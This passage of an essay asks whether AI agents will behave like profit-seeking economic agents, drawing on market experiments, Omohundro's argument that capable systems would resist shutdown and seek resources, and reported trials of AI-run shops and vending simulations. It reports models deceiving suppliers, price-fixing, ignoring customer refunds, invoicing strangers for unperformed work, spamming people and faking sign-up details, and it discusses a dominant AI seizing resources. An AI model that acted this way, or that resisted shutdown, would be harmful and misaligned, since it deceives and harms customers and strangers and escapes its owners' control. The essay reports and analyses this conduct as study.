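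Becker also considered shoppers who stick to their habits. Someone who used to buy 9 kilograms of meat and 2 loaves would now need $190, so even with $150 they have to cut back. People who bought little meat can carry on as before, so the average amount of meat bought falls again.

A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore poor evidence that buyers are calculating anything, which affects how we should interpret Kagel and colleagues' animal experiments. In one, a rat had a fixed number of lever presses a day to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix, a sweet lemony drink. When both drinks required the same number of presses, it drank about 11 millilitres of root beer and 4 of the mix. The experimenters then doubled the number required for root beer, halved the number for the mix, and gave the rat enough presses to get its old amounts. It switched to about 8 millilitres of root beer and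 17 of the mix.

A rat that kept dividing its presses in the old proportion would have ended up with about 9 and 13. The real rat shifted further towards the cheaper drink, which suggests it was responding to the price and not just to the limit on its presses. But this is one animal, and the difference isn't large. The experiments also limited the rat's options, since it couldn't steal the root beer.

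The economist Israel Kirzner objected to Becker that shoppers who choose at random might explain how people respond to prices, but not how a market finds the right price. He argued that this requires traders who notice their mistakes and change their bids. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993).

The experiment used five markets with twelve traders each, half of them buyers and half sellers. Every buyer had a private value for each unit, and every seller a private cost. Anyone could announce a bid or an asking price at any time, and a sale took place when the two met. The traders were business students in some sessions and computer programs in others. The programs chose prices at random between 1 and 200, with no memory and no aim. One version of the program had a budget limit, so a buyer could not bid more than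 the unit was worth to it and a seller could not ask for less than its cost. The other version had no such limit.

Gode and Sunder then measured the total gains from trade as a share of the largest total possible. The students achieved about 98 percent, and the random programs with a limit achieved almost 99 percent. Without the limit, the programs achieved about 78 percent on average and less than half in the worst market.

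The limit makes such a difference because it rules out every trade that would reduce total gains. If a unit is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the seller 70, the sale adds 50 to total gains at any price between the two. The programs with a limit could make only sales of this kind, so they lost gains only when a buyer who valued the unit less, or a seller whose cost was higher, took a better trader's place. Without the limit, a buyer who valued a unit at 40 might buy it from a seller whose cost was 140, reducing total gains by 100.

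These traders were not as good at finding the right price. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that their average prices come close to the theoretical equilibrium only in certain markets, such as those where supply and demand are roughly mirror images. The rule against buying at a loss also produces some of the behavior that we normally credit to motives, since a program that follows it acts as if it had a little self-interest. But the experimenters imposed that rule from outside, as a court or a bank might. A market of very strange agents could therefore look quite ordinary where somebody enforces budgets and contracts. The result does not apply to an agent strong enough to ignore the rules.

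Armen Alchian described another way for order to arise in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict which road will still have cars running on it the next day, without knowing anything about the drivers. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs will survive and others will close, even if no owner understands why. As with Tullock's insects, survival produces this order without anyone having to calculate.

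Alchian pointed out that surviving firms need only make a profit, not the largest possible one. Sidney Winter added in 1964 that selection works only if firms keep doing whatever made them successful, and grow because of it. Human firms often don't, because good managers retire and successful companies change their habits. A company that copied an AI would copy its habits exactly, so selection might work better on AIs than on firms. But selection also needs variety, and there would be little of it if thousands of businesses all ran on the same three models.

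### Would any capable agent want resources?

Budgets and selection act on an agent from outside. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would also have its own reasons to seek resources, whatever its goal, unless its designers prevented this. His example was a chess-playing robot. It could play better with more computing power and could not play if it were switched off, so it would have reasons to acquire hardware and resist being switched off, although nobody had designed it to do either. Thompson gives the example of an AI that has to clean a factory and is more likely to succeed if it collects the supplies it needs. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

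Omohundro also thought that such systems would come to resemble the consistent agents of economics textbooks. Suppose somebody prefers being in Berkeley to Palo Alto, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Palo Alto to San Francisco. They could pay for taxis all day and end up where they started. A system that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such loops from its preferences, since they waste resources it could use elsewhere.

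The argument is plausible for goals that more resources would always serve better, but many goals aren't like that. Suppose an AI's only aim is to deliver one parcel by Friday, and it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. A second van would raise that chance to 99.5 percent. But if taking the van without permission created a 1 percent risk that the AI's owners would switch it off before the delivery, its chance of success would fall to about 98.5 percent, so it should leave the van alone. An AI that wanted to deliver as many parcels as possible forever might accept the same risk to get a fleet of vans.

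In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the general claim by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that keep their options open, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires, but he did not find a general lean towards acquiring resources. Real developers don't pick goals at random, though, and a company that wants an AI to earn money may well give it a goal that requires resources.

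The argument also leaves open how an agent would get resources, since a chess robot could buy computers or steal them. And it applies to systems that pursue goals consistently, which we can't assume the AI agents of 2026 do.

### AI agents in shops and markets

Companies have been giving AI agents money and telling them to make more. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by a version of its model Claude that the staff called Claudius. The shop lost money in the first phase. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discounts and selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

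For the second phase, Anthropic installed newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the chief executive, which approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled refunds.

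Both were still easy to fool. They agreed to fix a price for a later delivery of onions, even though a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When a colleague reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, well below the California minimum wage. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the AI to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

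Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also runs a simulation. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an AI operates an imaginary vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The AI starts with $500 and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, which Futurism called a major improvement. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what the best AI earned.

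AI agents can find buying as hard as selling. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents order meals and services for customers from other AI agents. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from. But they all strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. Some of the weaker models also sent all their customers' payments to sellers that manipulated them. These models are now old, but the failure matters for Alchian's argument because if buyers take the first offer, selection favours quick sellers over cheap or good ones.

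AI models have done worse running real businesses than simulated ones. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models were each given $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for over $12,000 for work it had not done, though the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Most of the agents slept more than half the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

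In a larger trial, three of the strongest models available each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists some of the results, including those for Santa Picked Up, a service for Christmas customers that made four sales and lost $177. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals.

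| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of computing. Astra came first because it spent very little on advertising and turned customers away, but an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it.

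Physical shops run by AI are struggling too. An AI called Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of running a San Francisco shop at a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, according to the headline of a visitor's report, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Another AI, Mona, runs a Stockholm café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

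### Too nice or not good enough?

These losses have two obvious explanations. The models may give things away because developers train them to be helpful, or they may be trying to make money, as instructed, but lack the skill. The difference matters for forecasting because progress in AI should remove a lack of skill but would not necessarily change the models' goals.

Anthropic suspects that helpfulness caused many of the problems in its shop, where the models behaved like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The discounts fit this explanation well, since Claudius could see what its stock had cost and still wanted to be lenient. The onion contract looks more like a result of ignorance, and it's hard to say whether helpfulness or ignorance explains why an AI believes a liar.

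Andon Labs' simulations separate the two better because they record how each model behaved as well as what it earned. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was more honest than its recent predecessors and made much less money. Most of the failures Andon Labs describes came from a lack of skill rather than from honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, accepted roughly double the price from legitimate ones and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

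It also earned more when Andon Labs set it to reason less. At the highest setting it used about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory, so it had to replace its records with summaries more often. Andon Labs guesses that it forgot things. Luna seems to have had a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that when Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

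Dishonest models didn't reliably earn more either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it under the name of market stabilisation. The model earned less than Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine alone, and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 when the three competed.

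Claude Opus 5 was ruthless and successful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with its competitors. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that nothing would happen if it ignored their emails. Complaints to the management produced only an automatic reply. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. TechFeed gives the final balances in one round as about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. Treating customers decently therefore cost Sol little, since its refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5 percent of a balance of that size.

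These simulations show that trained niceness does not prevent a model from pursuing money when it is told to win. They are weaker evidence about real business, because the models often realised that no real people would be hurt. But Qwen's invoices went to real people. In the trial that ended in December, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a real sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon made up two birth dates.

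Lack of skill seems to explain most of the losses in that trial. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business. Its revenue was $698 and its total loss about $1,015, so it must have spent around $1,713. At the human rate, the same advertisements would have brought in about $1,642. It would then have nearly broken even before the cost of computing, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. The trial covered only a few days of Christmas trade, so the evidence is limited, but the gap is small enough that somewhat better models could close it.

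The owners wrote the goal of making a profit into these agents' instructions, and none of the agents seems to have wanted profit beforehand. Some pursued the goal by cheating, while others went idle.

### When competition forces the issue

If AI agents get their motives from training and instructions, whether they behave economically depends on what happens to the ones that don't. At the moment, very little happens to them. A café owner who paid herself more than the café made in sales would soon have to close, but companies keep Mona and Luna running to learn from them. Alchian's filter therefore does not yet apply to their shops, though it may already apply to the models, since businesses will pay for and copy the ones that earn them money.

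Competition constrains an agent more tightly when profits are thin. In the earlier example, each of Hanson's ems costs $5,000 a year to run. If competition has pushed an em's pay down to $5,050, an em that spends $100 a year on something it cares about will make a loss, and its owner will replace it. If the pay is $7,500, the same em can spend $2,500 a year as it likes, so it could be generous, lazy or devoted to chess and still survive.

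Competition acts slowly when profits are high. Suppose half of all AI-run companies reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a year, while the other half spend part of their profits on goals of their own, as Kulveit thinks AIs might, and grow by 5 percent. After fifty years the first group would be about ten times as large as the second, and after a hundred years about a hundred times. Companies that behave as textbooks predict would then make up most of the economy, but the second group would still exist and would be richer than when it started.

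Agents that collude can keep their profits high. In one simulated run, Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Economists would expect this from sellers who want money and can talk to each other, but collusion also weakens the competitive pressure that would force agents with other goals to behave economically. Copies of a single model might find it especially easy to collude.

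An agent with no serious rivals would be under little such pressure. It could take what it wanted, so it wouldn't have a budget in Becker's sense, and no competitor would replace it if it wasted half its resources. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and he meant firms that still had to obey the law. A dominant AI would still have opportunity costs, because a tonne of steel in a monument can't also be in a power station. But it would choose between such uses by its own values, which we could not work out from prices.

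Thompson's taxing ruler is one such agent, and it behaves economically because it is patient and wants as many paperclips as it can get. It would treat people differently if it wanted a fixed number of paperclips and already had them. The economist Joshua Gans has suggested another reason why even a very acquisitive AI might hold back. To seize everything, it would have to delegate work to other AIs that it might not be able to control. Thompson instead assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers it uses.

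We could also infer something about an agent's motives from how it came to dominate. If it outgrew thousands of competitors on thin profits, it probably cared about resources, or at least acted as if it did, and it might well continue to out of habit. But a single laboratory could, through one sudden advance, produce a dominant agent that had never needed to earn the resources it used. Its motives would be whatever its training had produced.
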